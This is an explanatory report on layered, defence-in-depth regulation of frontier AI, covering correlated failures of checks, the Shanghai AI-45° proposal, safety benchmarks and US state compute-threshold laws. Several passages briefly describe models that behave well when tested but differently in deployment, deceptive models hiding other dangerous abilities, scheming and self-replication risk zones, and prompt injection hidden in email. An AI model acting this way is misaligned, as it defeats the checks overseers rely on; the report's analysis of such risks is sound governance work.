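# Governance Measures for Trustworthy Artificial General Intelligence: What a Layered Regulatory Approach Would Require

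## What layered regulation of advanced AI means

Layered regulation governs a hazardous technology through several separate checks, so that no single check has to be perfect. To protect the public from dangerous artificial intelligence (AI) systems, the law might require a company to show evidence of safety before it trains a model, let outsiders verify that evidence before release, and answer to a regulator when something goes wrong. Engineers call this principle defence in depth and have applied it to nuclear plants since the 1950s. Their experience shows both what it can achieve and how it can fail.

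### The basic terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds skilled people across most intellectual work. No law has a settled definition of it, and academic definitions differ. In *A Layered Model for AI Governance*, Gasser and Almeida (2017) contrasted weak AI, which does one narrow task such as finding patterns on a CT scan, with strong AI, which has "genuine intelligence and self-awareness" and can apply it to any problem. Self-awareness is of little use to regulators because they have no test for it. They can measure ability across many tasks, but people can still disagree about how many tasks are enough and how skilled the humans in the comparison should be. If a law took effect only once AGI existed, people would therefore dispute when it applied.

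Proposals therefore tend to target frontier models and their developers, which are easier to identify. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, and a frontier developer is a company that trains one. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), an early and detailed proposal, defines a frontier model more narrowly, as a highly capable foundation model that could have capabilities dangerous enough to severely threaten public safety. (A foundation model learns from broad data, and people can adapt it to many tasks.) The definition includes the word "could" because many of the proposed rules would have to apply before anyone knew whether a model was dangerous. Some of the paper's authors preferred to define the frontier by novelty alone, since a definition based on danger requires a judgement about danger before the rules can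 apply. The simpler definition avoids this problem but would also cover some harmless models.

A system is trustworthy if it is reliably safe and outsiders can check the evidence for that. Being trusted is a different matter. Choung, David and Seberger (2023), in *A Multilevel Framework for AI Governance*, review psychological research in which a few cues that a user is dealing with a machine were enough to suggest accuracy and neutrality, whether or not the machine deserved the credit. They also note that large technology companies publish statements about trustworthy AI, and that it remains to be seen how well practice matches them. (Trustworthy AGI is also the goal of the AI-45° paper, a proposal from Shanghai to keep safety level with capability.)

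A layer, finally, is one separate check in a regulatory system, with its own trigger, responsible body and consequence.

### Why a general-purpose system is harder to regulate

A regulator can ask for trials of a medicine's intended use, and can do the same for an AI system with one job. Anderljung and colleagues leave narrow models out of their proposal, even dangerous ones. If a developer builds a system to search for toxic compounds, for example, the harm is foreseeable and a targeted rule can address it. A general-purpose model has no fixed list of uses, and they trace the difficulty of regulating it to three problems.

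They call the first the unexpected capabilities problem. Overall performance tends to improve smoothly as developers add computation and data, but particular skills, such as modular arithmetic or answering questions in Farsi, have appeared suddenly. Researchers dispute how real these jumps are. Even without such jumps, nobody can test a model on every task it might perform, and its abilities keep growing after release. Users discovered that asking a model to reason step by step made it markedly better at solving problems. Customers also train models further on their own data or connect them to search engines and other tools. A test result therefore describes only the model as it was when tested, with the tools it had then.

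The deployment safety problem is that developers cannot reliably stop people from misusing a model once it is in use. Some people word their requests to get around its refusals. Others hide instructions in an email that an AI assistant will later read. Often the harm depends on context the developer never sees, since the same skill can be used to draft a company memo or propaganda.

Proliferation makes both problems worse. Training a leading model cost tens of millions of dollars in 2023, while running a finished one cost far less. In February of that year, Meta let researchers apply for access to LLaMA's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Within a week, users had posted them on several websites. Stanford researchers then spent less than $600 adapting LLaMA to imitate ChatGPT, though later work suggests that such imitations fall short of the original. If someone discovers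 a dangerous ability after a model's weights are public, the developer cannot recall the copies people have already downloaded.

A check at release would therefore come too late if the model had already been stolen, and it would miss an ability that users discover a year later. Anderljung and colleagues conclude that regulation has to act during development, at deployment and after deployment.

### Defence in depth

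In the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Defense in Depth*, the agency's historian, Thomas Wellock, traces the idea of layered defense to the First World War. The French and German armies dug deep systems of connected trenches so that an enemy who broke through the front line would meet another behind it. Engineers of the Second World War plutonium reactors at Hanford, Washington, also planned "lines of defense." These ranged from trained operators and sealed fuel rods, through shielding walls and backup cooling, to a "last ditch" device that would have destroyed the reactor to save the people running it. The phrase "defense in depth" seems to have entered the nuclear field in 1958. In 1965, Glenn Seaborg, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, applied it to civilian reactors in a letter to Congress.

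Engineers use defense in depth because the unexpected may still happen even after they plan for every accident they can conceive of. *How the NRC Uses a Defense-in-Depth Approach Today to Protect the Public* (Drouin, 2016) describes four layers that a reactor might have. Fire-safe doors and earthquake-resistant buildings keep events from disturbing the reactor. If an event does disturb it, emergency cooling protects the core, a leak-tight containment structure holds back any radioactivity, and emergency plans protect the public if some escapes. The NRC's definition, quoted in *Risk Informed and Performance Based Evaluation of Defense-in-depth* (Wallace, Fleming and Afzali, 2018), calls for enough layers that "no single layer, no matter how robust, is exclusively relied upon".

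Having several layers is not enough. Drouin distinguishes three properties, using pumps as an example. Redundancy means having more than one pump. Independence means that each pump has its own piping and compartment, so one burst pipe or flooded room cannot disable them all. Without independence, two pumps in the same room may appear as two layers on a diagram, but a single flood would disable both. Diversity means that some pumps run on electric motors and others on steam.

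The best-known picture of the idea was sketched on a napkin in a pub in 1987. Larouzee and Le Coze (2020), in *Good and bad reasons*, recount how the nuclear engineer John Wreathall drew overlapping planes for the defences and James Reason, a psychologist who studied human error, added the holes. Rob Lee suggested the comparison with Swiss cheese in the early 1990s, a 1995 book on aviation maintenance made some use of it, and Reason presented it to doctors in the *British Medical Journal* in 2000. That article, *Human error* (Reason, 2000), describes each defence as a slice whose holes keep opening, shutting and moving. A hole in one slice usually does no harm. An accident happens when holes in many slices line up for a moment and the hazard passes through.

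*The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents* presents the holes as opening and closing at random, so that they line up by chance. Reason also wrote about latent conditions, weaknesses that lie unnoticed in an organisation until something sets them off, and he had earlier compared them to pathogens in a body. Larouzee and Le Coze explain that, on this view, the higher a person's rank, the more power they have to create such weaknesses. A manager who cuts the maintenance budget can open a hole in every slice at once, so an additional slice may not bring the large gain in safety that it would if the holes lined up only by chance.

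### The arithmetic of shared failures

A made-up example shows how much this matters. Suppose that 1,000 dangerous models pass through three checks: the developer's own risk assessment, an outside audit and a government review. Each check misses 10% of dangerous models. If the checks fail independently, 100 models get past the first, 10 of those get past the second, and one gets past the third:

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1%.

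Now suppose that half of each check's misses share one cause. For example, 50 of the 1,000 models might behave well whenever they are tested, and all three checks rely on tests. All 50 then get through. Each check also misses 50 of the other 950 models, about 5.3%, for reasons of its own. The chance that all three miss any given one of these models is 0.053 cubed, which adds about a seventh of a model on average. The total is just over 50 in 1,000, or about 5%, which is fifty times as many as before. Each check is still as good as it was, so examining the checks one at a time would not reveal the difference between the two systems.

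Layers help only to the extent that they fail for different reasons. Adding a fourth check with the same blind spot as the first three leaves the share of dangerous models that get through at 5%, while adding one that also misses 10% of them, but for unrelated reasons, reduces it to 0.5%. Even if only a tenth of the misses share a cause, rather than half, the original three checks let through about 1.1% of dangerous models, about eleven times the figure for independent checks.

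Shared causes of failure are easy to find in AI. A company, its auditor and its regulator may all use the same published tests, or the auditor and the regulator may both work from results that the company supplied. A model may also behave well in testing but differently in deployment, and Anderljung and colleagues call such differences a known phenomenon in machine learning.

Having several layers of protection can also lead people to neglect each one. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Plato's Perspective on Nuclear Power Plant Problems* describes how the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) let the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio keep running with known safety problems. The NRC reasoned that an accident in which the defect mattered was unlikely, or that a backup system would probably limit the damage. The group argues that this reasoning would have been sound if either problem had existed by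 itself. An AI developer could make the same mistake by releasing a model with weak refusals because a monitoring team will catch misuse, while keeping that team small because the model is supposed to refuse.

More layers also cost more, and not every activity needs them all. In 2000, advisers to the NRC wrote in *Use of Defense in Depth in Risk-Informing NMSS Activities* that the measures can be graded according to risk. Compute thresholds are an attempt to do the same for AI by applying rules only above a set amount of training computation.

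### Three meanings of "layer"

Writers on AI governance use the word for different things, and not all of them give the protection that an engineer would expect.

Sometimes the layers are the stages of a model's life, from development through deployment to later changes. Checks at different stages can back each other up, since monitoring after release may catch what a test before release missed.

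Other writers sort the layers by who makes the rules, whether that is the company, the state or an international body. Choung and colleagues use governments, corporations and citizens as their layers, but doubt that citizens can do much alone while so few people understand the technology. A company policy and a national law can act as separate barriers, as long as the state does not accept the company's conclusions without checking them.

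Layers can also be levels of abstraction. Gasser and Almeida put data and algorithms at the bottom, ethical principles above them, and social and legal institutions on top. They took the idea from computer networks, where layering reduces the number of connections a designer has to consider at once. *A Five-Layer Framework for AI Governance* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) goes from laws to standards, assessment procedures, tools and metrics, and finally certification. In its example, a law requires AI systems to be fair, a standard defines what fairness requires, a procedure sets out how to assess it, a tool measures it, and an auditor certifies the result.

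This last arrangement is useful, but it is a chain, so each added link makes failure more likely. If the tool measures the wrong thing, the certificate is worthless however good the law is. If five links are each sound 90% of the time and fail independently, the whole chain is sound only 59% of the time (0.9^5). Extra levels of this kind add detail but no redundancy. In defence in depth, each layer must be able to stop a dangerous model, or limit the harm, when the others have failed.

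### Standards, information and enforcement

Every such layer needs some common machinery, and Anderljung and colleagues describe it as three building blocks.

The first is a process for setting safety standards. Developers would pilot practices, and outside experts, academics and consumer representatives would help refine them until governments could turn them into law. The paper suggests four initial practices: assess each model for dangerous capabilities and controllability, involve independent experts, base the conditions of release on the assessed risk, and repeat the assessment when new information appears. Decisions would range from release without special restrictions to no release. The paper acknowledged in 2023 that a robust set of tests to support these standards did not yet exist.

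Regulators also need to see what developers are doing. They could ask for voluntary disclosure, require reports, commission audits or protect employees who disclose dangers. However, a collection of sensitive details about frontier models would attract thieves.

The remaining block is enforcement, with options ranging from mild to severe. Companies could certify themselves, which the authors think is unlikely to be enough. A supervisory authority could fine offenders, name them publicly or shut them out of the market. Those penalties follow an offence, whereas licensing requires approval beforehand. A licence to deploy a model would resemble the approval of a new drug. Licences to develop a product are rarer, but the United States already certifies experimental aircraft before test flights and registers most people who hold certain dangerous pathogens. The argument for licensing development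 is that thieves can steal a model before its release, and that companies use models internally before releasing them to the public.

The authors would reserve licensing for the highest-risk activities. They warn that their proposal could slow innovation, give more power to the few companies with licences, be abused by governments, and lead regulators to adopt the industry's views. They assume that frontier models will stay expensive to train. If millions of people could build one, the rules would have to focus more on use. Several of the authors worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, which such rules would probably cover, so they had both inside knowledge and an interest in the outcome.

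Layers of regulation that rely on the same standard or the same information can fail together. If the standard omits a danger, the developer, the auditor and the licensing authority will all miss it. The same holds when all the information comes from the developer. A layered system therefore needs more than one source of tests and evidence.

The table sets out six layers that a complete system might have, regardless of what any one country's law now provides. A capability threshold is a tested level of dangerous ability above which a developer must have stronger safeguards. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside a developer with nearly the same access as an employee.

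| Layer | Trigger | Responsible body | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | A planned or finished model passes a compute threshold or a capability threshold | Legislature sets the rule; regulator keeps it current | The developer must register, and the other duties begin |
| Risk assessment and safety case | The developer plans to train a frontier model or put one to use, including inside the company | Developer | The developer adds safeguards, or waits until the evidence is sufficient |
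| Independent verification | The developer submits its evidence, or an embedded evaluator finds a problem during development | Outside auditors and embedded evaluators | The regulator receives a separate finding and can demand corrections |
| Power to approve, delay or block | The safety case fails, or tests show a capability that the safeguards cannot contain | Government regulator | The developer may not train, use or release the model until the regulator agrees |
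| Response to incidents | A model causes or nearly causes serious harm, or a developer breaks a rule | Developer reports; regulator and courts act | Shutdown of the model, fines, or compensation for victims |
| International agreement | A state or developer passes an agreed limit, or another state suspects that it has | Participating states and any inspection body they create | Inspection, followed by whatever penalties the states have agreed |

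## The Shanghai proposal to keep safety level with capability

Several of the layers above take effect when a model becomes too capable for its safeguards, so a regulator needs some way to compare the two. In December 2024, four researchers at the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a nonprofit research institute, proposed that safety should improve at the same rate as capability. *Towards AI-45° Law* (Yang, Lu and colleagues, 2024) calls this principle a law, although it is a recommendation about how AI should develop.

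### The 45° line and the red and yellow lines

The Shanghai proposal plots capability on the horizontal axis and safety on the vertical axis. If both improve at the same rate, AI moves along a 45° line. The proposal allows some deviation but doesn't specify how much. According to the proposal, AI is now far below the line, and the result is "crippled AI", meaning powerful systems that break easily.

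They blame the habit of adding protections only after building a model and finding a weakness in it. A defence for image recognition does little for speech recognition. Red teaming, in which testers attack a system to look for flaws, finds only some of them. People can tamper with the watermarks that identify AI-generated content, and guardrails added afterwards often make a model less useful.

Red lines mark catastrophic or irreversible outcomes. Yang and colleagues take five from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists: autonomous replication or improvement, power-seeking, assistance with weapons development, cyberattacks, and deception. Deception is the hardest to test for, because a model that deceives well could also hide the other four.

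On the graph, the red lines occupy the lower right, where capability is high and safety is low. A red line is normally something an AI system must never do, but here a developer can leave the red-line region by adding safety, without giving up any capability. For example, a model that can carry out serious cyberattacks has crossed the line under an absolute rule, but on the graph it may be acceptable if its safeguards are strong enough. The absolute rule is easier to defend if thieves might steal the model and remove its safeguards.

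The yellow line is an early warning that a model is approaching this region. A developer would need to do only basic testing until a model crosses the line, after which it would need stronger evidence and stricter safety procedures. The proposal is meant to extend company policies such as Anthropic's. It calls for scientists to agree on where the line should be, but does not suggest a position.

If AI is already below the line, improving safety and capability at the same rate will keep it there. A system with 60 points of capability and 40 of safety that gains 20 of each ends up with 80 and 60, still 20 points apart. To get back to the line, safety has to improve faster for a while, or capability has to slow down.

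*R²AI* (2025), the laboratory's later restatement of the proposal, allows temporary deviations from the line but warns that staying below it raises the risk of catastrophe and that rising above it may stall innovation needlessly. The line therefore sets both a minimum and a maximum level of safety. Regulators have good reason to enforce the minimum, but it is harder to see why a law should stop a company from making its product safer than the line requires.

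### Three layers and the ladder of causation

To show how developers could follow the line, Yang and colleagues sort safety techniques into three layers, based on the "ladder of causation" of Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who studies cause and effect. Pearl's ladder has three rungs. For example, a doctor may notice that patients who take a drug recover more often (association), ask what would happen if she gave it to everyone (intervention), or ask whether a patient who took it and recovered would have recovered without it (counterfactual).

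In the approximate alignment layer, which corresponds to association, developers fit a model to human values by showing it examples. They can use supervised fine-tuning, which is further training on good answers to questions, or machine unlearning, which removes the influence of particular data such as private information.

In the intervenable layer, people can inspect and correct the model's reasoning. The methods include reinforcement learning from human feedback, where people's ratings of a model's answers guide its training, and mechanistic interpretability, where researchers alter features inside the model to see how its behaviour changes. Under the proposal, every step of reasoning should be traceable, so that an operator could step in while the model is working.

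The reflectable layer corresponds to counterfactuals. A model would review its own decisions, estimate what would have happened if it had chosen differently, and correct itself. It would use a world model, an internal representation of how its actions affect its surroundings, and several models might check each other. According to the proposal, current systems largely lack this ability.

The proposal follows Pearl only loosely. His rungs separate questions by what someone must know to answer them, while the proposal's rungs separate methods. The reasoner also changes partway up, from a researcher who intervenes on the model in interpretability work to the model itself, which imagines the alternatives in the reflectable layer. Training a model with human feedback is an intervention in the everyday sense, but it doesn't necessarily make the model better at predicting the effects of interventions.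 Skill at counterfactual reasoning doesn't make a model safe either, because a deceptive model could use it to plan.

These layers also differ from those of defence in depth. They have no trigger, responsible body or consequence, and nearly all the methods are for developers to apply to their own models. The proposal does distinguish trustworthiness built into a system ("endogenous") from assurance provided from outside ("exogenous"), and a regulator would depend mainly on the latter.

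### Five levels of trustworthiness

The paper combines the layers with five levels of trustworthiness, each building on the one before:

| Level | What the system must do reliably |
|---|---|
| Perception | Gather and interpret information about its surroundings |
| Reasoning | Reason in steps that people can follow and verify |
| Decision-making | Make timely decisions that fit human values, and explain them, especially when acting in the physical world |
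| Autonomy | Adapt and plan by itself without departing from its goals and ethical limits |
| Collaboration | Work openly and stably with people and other AI systems |

The Shanghai proposal places Llama 2 and 3, Qwen and InternLM at the perception level, even when developers had improved them with human feedback. It places OpenAI's o1-preview at the reasoning level and in a basic form of the reflectable layer, because the model reviewed safety policies while it reasoned.

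The paper assigns models to these levels based on how developers built them. It reports no test that a model had to pass, and leaves empirical validation to future work. A developer could therefore move a model up a level by adding a self-review step that didn't change its behaviour. The paper also notes in a footnote that "trustworthiness" sometimes means only that users trust a system. A regulator would need a test for each level before attaching legal duties to it.

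### What would turn the four measures into rules

The paper ends with four governance measures, each in a short paragraph that describes a goal or a difficulty. To become a rule, each measure would need a duty, a body to enforce it and evidence of compliance.

Lifecycle management means governing a system from development through deployment to retirement. A law could require developers to open a safety file when they plan to train a frontier model and to update it whenever they retrain the model or give it new tools. A regulator would keep a register of these files and could withdraw a model whose file was out of date. The evidence would be dated test results for each version and records of changes and incidents. Retirement is the difficult stage for models with public weights. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) treats these models separately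 because nobody can recall them. The regulator would therefore have to make its main decision about them before release.

Multi-stakeholder governance gives governments, companies, academics and civil society a part in decisions. Without a rule for how they decide, it may produce little more than meetings. The regulator's main duty would be to publish draft thresholds, invite objections and answer them in writing. A standing panel could advise on where to set yellow lines, and most of its members should have no financial stake in the outcome. Outsiders could then check the published submissions, the members' declared interests and the reasons for each decision. Tse and colleagues' framework shows why interests matter. Its contributors came from Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, and Z.AI, a company that releases open models. Z.AI knows these models well but would also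 be subject to any strict rules on them.

Governance for good covers human rights, bias, misuse, innovation and public trust, which is too much for a single duty. A legislature would have to choose particular harms to prohibit. For example, it could forbid lenders from using an AI system that treats applicants worse because of their race. An existing financial or equality regulator could enforce this by comparing lending decisions across racial groups and submitting pairs of test applications that differ only in the applicant's race. Public trust should probably not be a duty, since an advertising campaign could raise it without making AI safer.

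The last measure treats AI safety as a global public good. Everyone benefits from a public good, whether or not they contribute to it, so each country is tempted to rely on others to provide it. States would therefore have a duty to fund safety research, publish their test methods and warn each other about dangerous capabilities. National safety institutes could do much of this work, but holding every country to it would require an international body. Budgets, published tests and records of warnings would show which countries had contributed.

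This idea has some support among scientists. According to Concordia AI's *Special Edition* on the World AI Conference, Chinese and international scientists signed a "Shanghai Consensus" calling for red lines and for research into systems that are safe by design. Zhou Bowen, the AI-45° paper's corresponding author, sat on the steering committee of *Singapore Consensus 2026*, by Casper and Mindermann (2026), another international statement on AI safety. The committee's members served as individuals, and neither document binds a government.

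### Whether safety and capability can share a scale

An angle of 45° is meaningful only if both axes have comparable units. Suppose a new model completes 60% of a set of coding tasks, up from 40%, and refuses 90% of harmful requests, up from 80%. Two correct calculations then give opposite results. In percentage points, capability rose by 20 and safety by 10, so the path climbs at about 27° and safety is lagging. Measured by ratios, safety is ahead, because the model complies with half as many harmful requests as before, while its coding score is only one and a half times as high.

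The laboratory's own capability score has a similar problem. In Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), a report on tests of 18 models, the researchers rescaled each benchmark (a standard set of test questions or tasks) so that the worst model scored 0 and the best scored 1:

rescaled score = (score − lowest score) / (highest score − lowest score)

On a knowledge test called MMLU-Pro, Llama-3.3-70B scored 71.2. The lowest model scored 48.0 and the highest 83.6, so Llama's rescaled score was 23.2/35.6, or 0.65. If the researchers had added a model that scored 95, Llama's rescaled score would have fallen to 0.49, even though Llama had not changed. Rescaling is a reasonable way to compare models in one round of testing, but a law could not use it to set a fixed point on a graph.

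*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024), which appeared five months before the AI-45° paper, showed that many safety benchmarks partly measure capability. The title refers to presenting a gain in capability as a gain in safety.

The researchers put the results of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks on the same statistical scale. They then used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of benchmarks on which the models differed most. This combination accounted for about 71% of the variation, and a model's position on it became its capabilities score. They ranked the models by this score and by each safety benchmark, scored so that higher always meant safer, and calculated the correlation between the rankings. A correlation of 1 means the same order, 0 means no consistent relationship, and −1 means the reverse order.

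| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers that people tend to prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats groups alike in decisions | 0.33 |
| Human Jailbreaks | Resists prompts written to defeat its refusals | −0.31 |
| Sycophancy | Does not simply repeat the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
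| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacks knowledge that could help make biological weapons | −0.88 |

For comparison, the capability benchmarks correlated with each other at 0.68 on average, and Ren and colleagues counted anything below 0.40 as low. They concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks closely tracked capability. The correlation could also depend on the formula used to measure the same property. For calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy, the Brier score had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy on a language test, while root mean square calibration error had a correlation of only 0.20.

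The choice of safety test can reverse the trend on the 45° graph. With TruthfulQA on the vertical axis, more capable models appear safer, and a developer could move up the graph simply by training a bigger model. The same models appear more dangerous as they improve if the axis uses WMDP instead.

Ren and colleagues argue that safety properties highly correlated with capability will probably improve anyway as models grow, so researchers should focus on other properties, even though the correlated ones can still be important. A benchmark with low correlation is not necessarily a good one. They recommend that new safety benchmarks report their correlation with capability, and that developers claim progress only when safety has improved by more than capability alone would explain. Their figures come from older models such as Llama 2 and Llama 3, but later studies have found related problems.

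In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) tested 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 39 of them for safety. Benchmarks presented as measuring the same safety concept often ranked the models quite differently. BBQ-accuracy is supposed to measure bias, and it is often the only bias result that companies publish with a new model. Its rankings agreed more with reasoning tests than with other bias tests. This supports an earlier finding by Ren and colleagues, who used a different method, that a version of BBQ tracked capability.

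Safety may not be a single thing that can be measured. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) applied a statistical method from educational testing to eight benchmarks and 134 models. A single underlying factor explained only 47% of the variation in results, while three explained 77%. One of the three was strictness in refusing requests. Models that did well on two tests of refusing harmful requests tended to do badly on OR-Bench-Hard, which checks whether a model also refuses harmless ones. A developer could therefore raise one safety score and lower another just by making its model refuse more often.

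Tests of AI agents, which use tools and take actions, disagree as well. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) found that three agent-safety benchmarks ranked the same 18 models differently. Llama-3.1-8B ranked safest on AgentHarm, which measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes. But in R-Judge, where models judge records of other agents' behaviour, it recognised only 4% of the safe records as safe. A weak model can also score well on AgentHarm because it fails at the harmful task.

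R-Judge's main score had a more basic flaw. About 52.7% of its records are unsafe, so a program that always answered "unsafe" would score (2 × 0.527)/(1 + 0.527), or 0.69. Five of the 21 models with usable results scored lower, although all five could tell some safe records from unsafe ones. Wang and colleagues also retracted their finding of an apparent trade-off between two of the benchmarks, because the correlation of −0.64 among seven models disappeared when they tested 18 models. They ran each model only once per benchmark and call their analyses exploratory.

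Regulators can avoid the problem of a common scale by setting a separate capability threshold for each dangerous ability. This keeps the yellow line and drops the 45° line. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers, none of them Chinese, that had published their own safety policies for frontier models.

### What the laboratory did next

In July 2025, the laboratory and Concordia AI published the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, which relies much more on thresholds than on the graph. They meant it as an example for developers to adopt, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). One of its red lines for biology is making harmful biological agents easier to acquire and spread. Its analysis of each risk covers the environment in which someone uses a model, the source of the threat, and the capability needed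 to cause harm. For instance, a model's hacking ability matters more if a criminal group can connect the model to a large network of hijacked computers.

The laboratory's 2025 report applied this method to its 18 models and divided the results into zones. In the green zone, a developer may deploy a model as usual and monitor it. The yellow zone calls for stronger safeguards and controlled deployment. In the red zone, the developer must suspend development, deployment or both until it has reduced the risk. No model reached the red zone.

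| Risk area | Zone in July 2025 |
|---|---|
| Cyber offence | All models green |
| Uncontrolled AI research and development | All models green |
| Self-replication | Most green, some reasoning models yellow |
| Strategic deception and scheming | Most green, some reasoning models yellow |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Most yellow |
| Biological and chemical risks | Yellow not ruled out for most models |
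| Collusion between AI agents | No zone assigned |

The biological and chemical result of "not ruled out" would trigger stricter duties if the developer had to prove that its model is below the yellow line, but not if the regulator had to prove that it is above. The framework can leave this legal question open because it is a voluntary example. For severe risks, there is a strong case for putting the burden of proof on the developer, which has better access to the model and can do the missing tests.

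In version 1.5 of *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested 13 newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and updated five of the seven risk areas. This version's overview table lists the tests but no longer has a column for zones. In one experiment, models became dishonest in unrelated subjects when only 1–5% of their training data was flawed. Among the remedies the researchers tried, one training method reduced the shift in models' opinions under persuasion by up to 62%, but reminding agents to behave safely gave only superficial protection when the agents changed their own memories and tools.

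The framework is now in its second edition. Tse and colleagues wrote their open-weight framework as a companion to it and describe six stages: identifying risks, setting thresholds, analysing risks, evaluating them, reducing them and governing the process. Many of the framework's procedures depend on a developer being able to restrict access, monitor use or withdraw a model. Developers can't do any of these once the weights are public, so Tse and colleagues recommend more cautious warning levels for open models. They also add a fourth factor to the analysis, society's ability to withstand harm.

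The laboratory also tried to build a model that follows the 45° line. *SafeWork-R1* (2025) describes a reasoning model that works with images as well as text. Its developers trained it in stages by reinforcement learning, using several automatic checkers to reward safe behaviour. They added ways for the model to reflect on its answers and for users to edit its chain of reasoning. They report that safety and general reasoning improved together, and conclude that the two need not conflict. If the result holds up, one training method can improve both on the chosen tests, but nobody has the common scale needed to show that they improved at equal rates.

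No outside group appears to have repeated the laboratory's tests or confirmed the claims for SafeWork-R1. The zone assignments are independent in one sense, because the laboratory was testing other companies' models. Zhou's page at Tsinghua University, which credits the 2025 report to Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025), notes that international AI safety institutions adopted the report. It doesn't name them, and they could have adopted the report without repeating its experiments. The laboratory did not include SafeWork-R1 in either round of its own risk tests.

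## Which developers and models the rules would cover

A yellow or red rating has no legal effect until a law specifies whose models must be tested. Each layer therefore needs a trigger, which is a fact about a model or company that creates a legal duty. Without a trigger, an auditor has no right to see a developer's documents, and a regulator may never learn that a model exists.

A mistake in the trigger does more damage than a mistake in a later check. If an audit misses a dangerous model, a government review may still catch it, but a model that falls outside the trigger never reaches either one. If 5% of dangerous models fall outside the trigger, at least 5% will get through, however many checks follow.

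California's frontier AI law, SB 53, lists useful criteria for a trigger, the test that decides which developers and models the rules cover. According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the statute, a state agency must review the law's definitions every year. The agency must consider, among other things, whether developers can tell before training that the rules will apply to them, how simple this is to determine, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. A trigger should also pick out the dangerous models, and the triggers that are easiest to check tend to do this badly.

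### The four laws

Three American states and the European Union have passed laws on the most capable general-purpose models. California's governor signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, as DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025) reports. New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that December, on condition that lawmakers amend it. According to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), the amended version she signed on 27 March 2026 closely follows California's law. Illinois's governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

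| Law | Enacted | Status in late 2026 | Scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | 2024 | These rules have applied since August 2025 | General-purpose models, with extra duties for those that pose "systemic risk", which the law presumes above 10^25 FLOP |
| California SB 53 | September 2025 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Developers of models above 10^26 FLOP, with extra duties if revenue exceeds $500 million |
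| New York RAISE Act | December 2025, amended March 2026 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Same thresholds, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York; university research is exempt |
| Illinois SB 315 | July 2026 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027, with some main duties from 2028 | Same thresholds |

The American thresholds match because New York and Illinois copied California's wording. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* both define a frontier model, as California does, as a foundation model trained using more than 10^26 operations. Anyone who trains one, or starts to, is a frontier developer and must publish basic facts about each new model and report serious incidents. A frontier developer counts as large if it and its affiliates together had more than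 $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Only large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and Illinois adds a yearly outside audit.

Under New York's RAISE Act, companies that only use, host or build on someone else's model are not frontier developers (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). A hospital that buys access to a chatbot therefore has no duties under the act.

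There is no equivalent federal law. Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie, describes several bipartisan bills in Congress, none of which had passed, and a narrower Connecticut law on whistleblowers and internal reporting. The federal government has opposed state rules on frontier AI, but CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus on published safety frameworks and lists similar bills in Michigan and Massachusetts.

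### How to count training compute

Developers can estimate training compute from two numbers. A model processes text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each token, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as much work again. That makes six operations:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

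Suppose a developer trains a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens:

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP

The result is 3.6 times the European threshold but only about a third of the American one. The EU would presume that this model poses systemic risk, while California would not count it as a frontier model at all. To reach 10^26 with the same number of parameters, the developer would need about 42 trillion tokens. (Some models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, and the formula then counts only those.)

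The formula covers pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. The state laws also count later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) cites estimates that these later stages had grown from about 1% of training compute to between 10% and 20%. At 20%, the total for the example rises to 4.5 × 10^25.

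One advantage of using compute as a trigger is that a developer has to plan its computing budget, so it knows before training whether it will cross the threshold. Caputo (2025) adds that regulators could track the resources that large training runs need and roughly predict a model's abilities from them, which kept the burden on a few big companies. But he argues that this reasoning depended on progress coming from pretraining, and that this basis is weakening.

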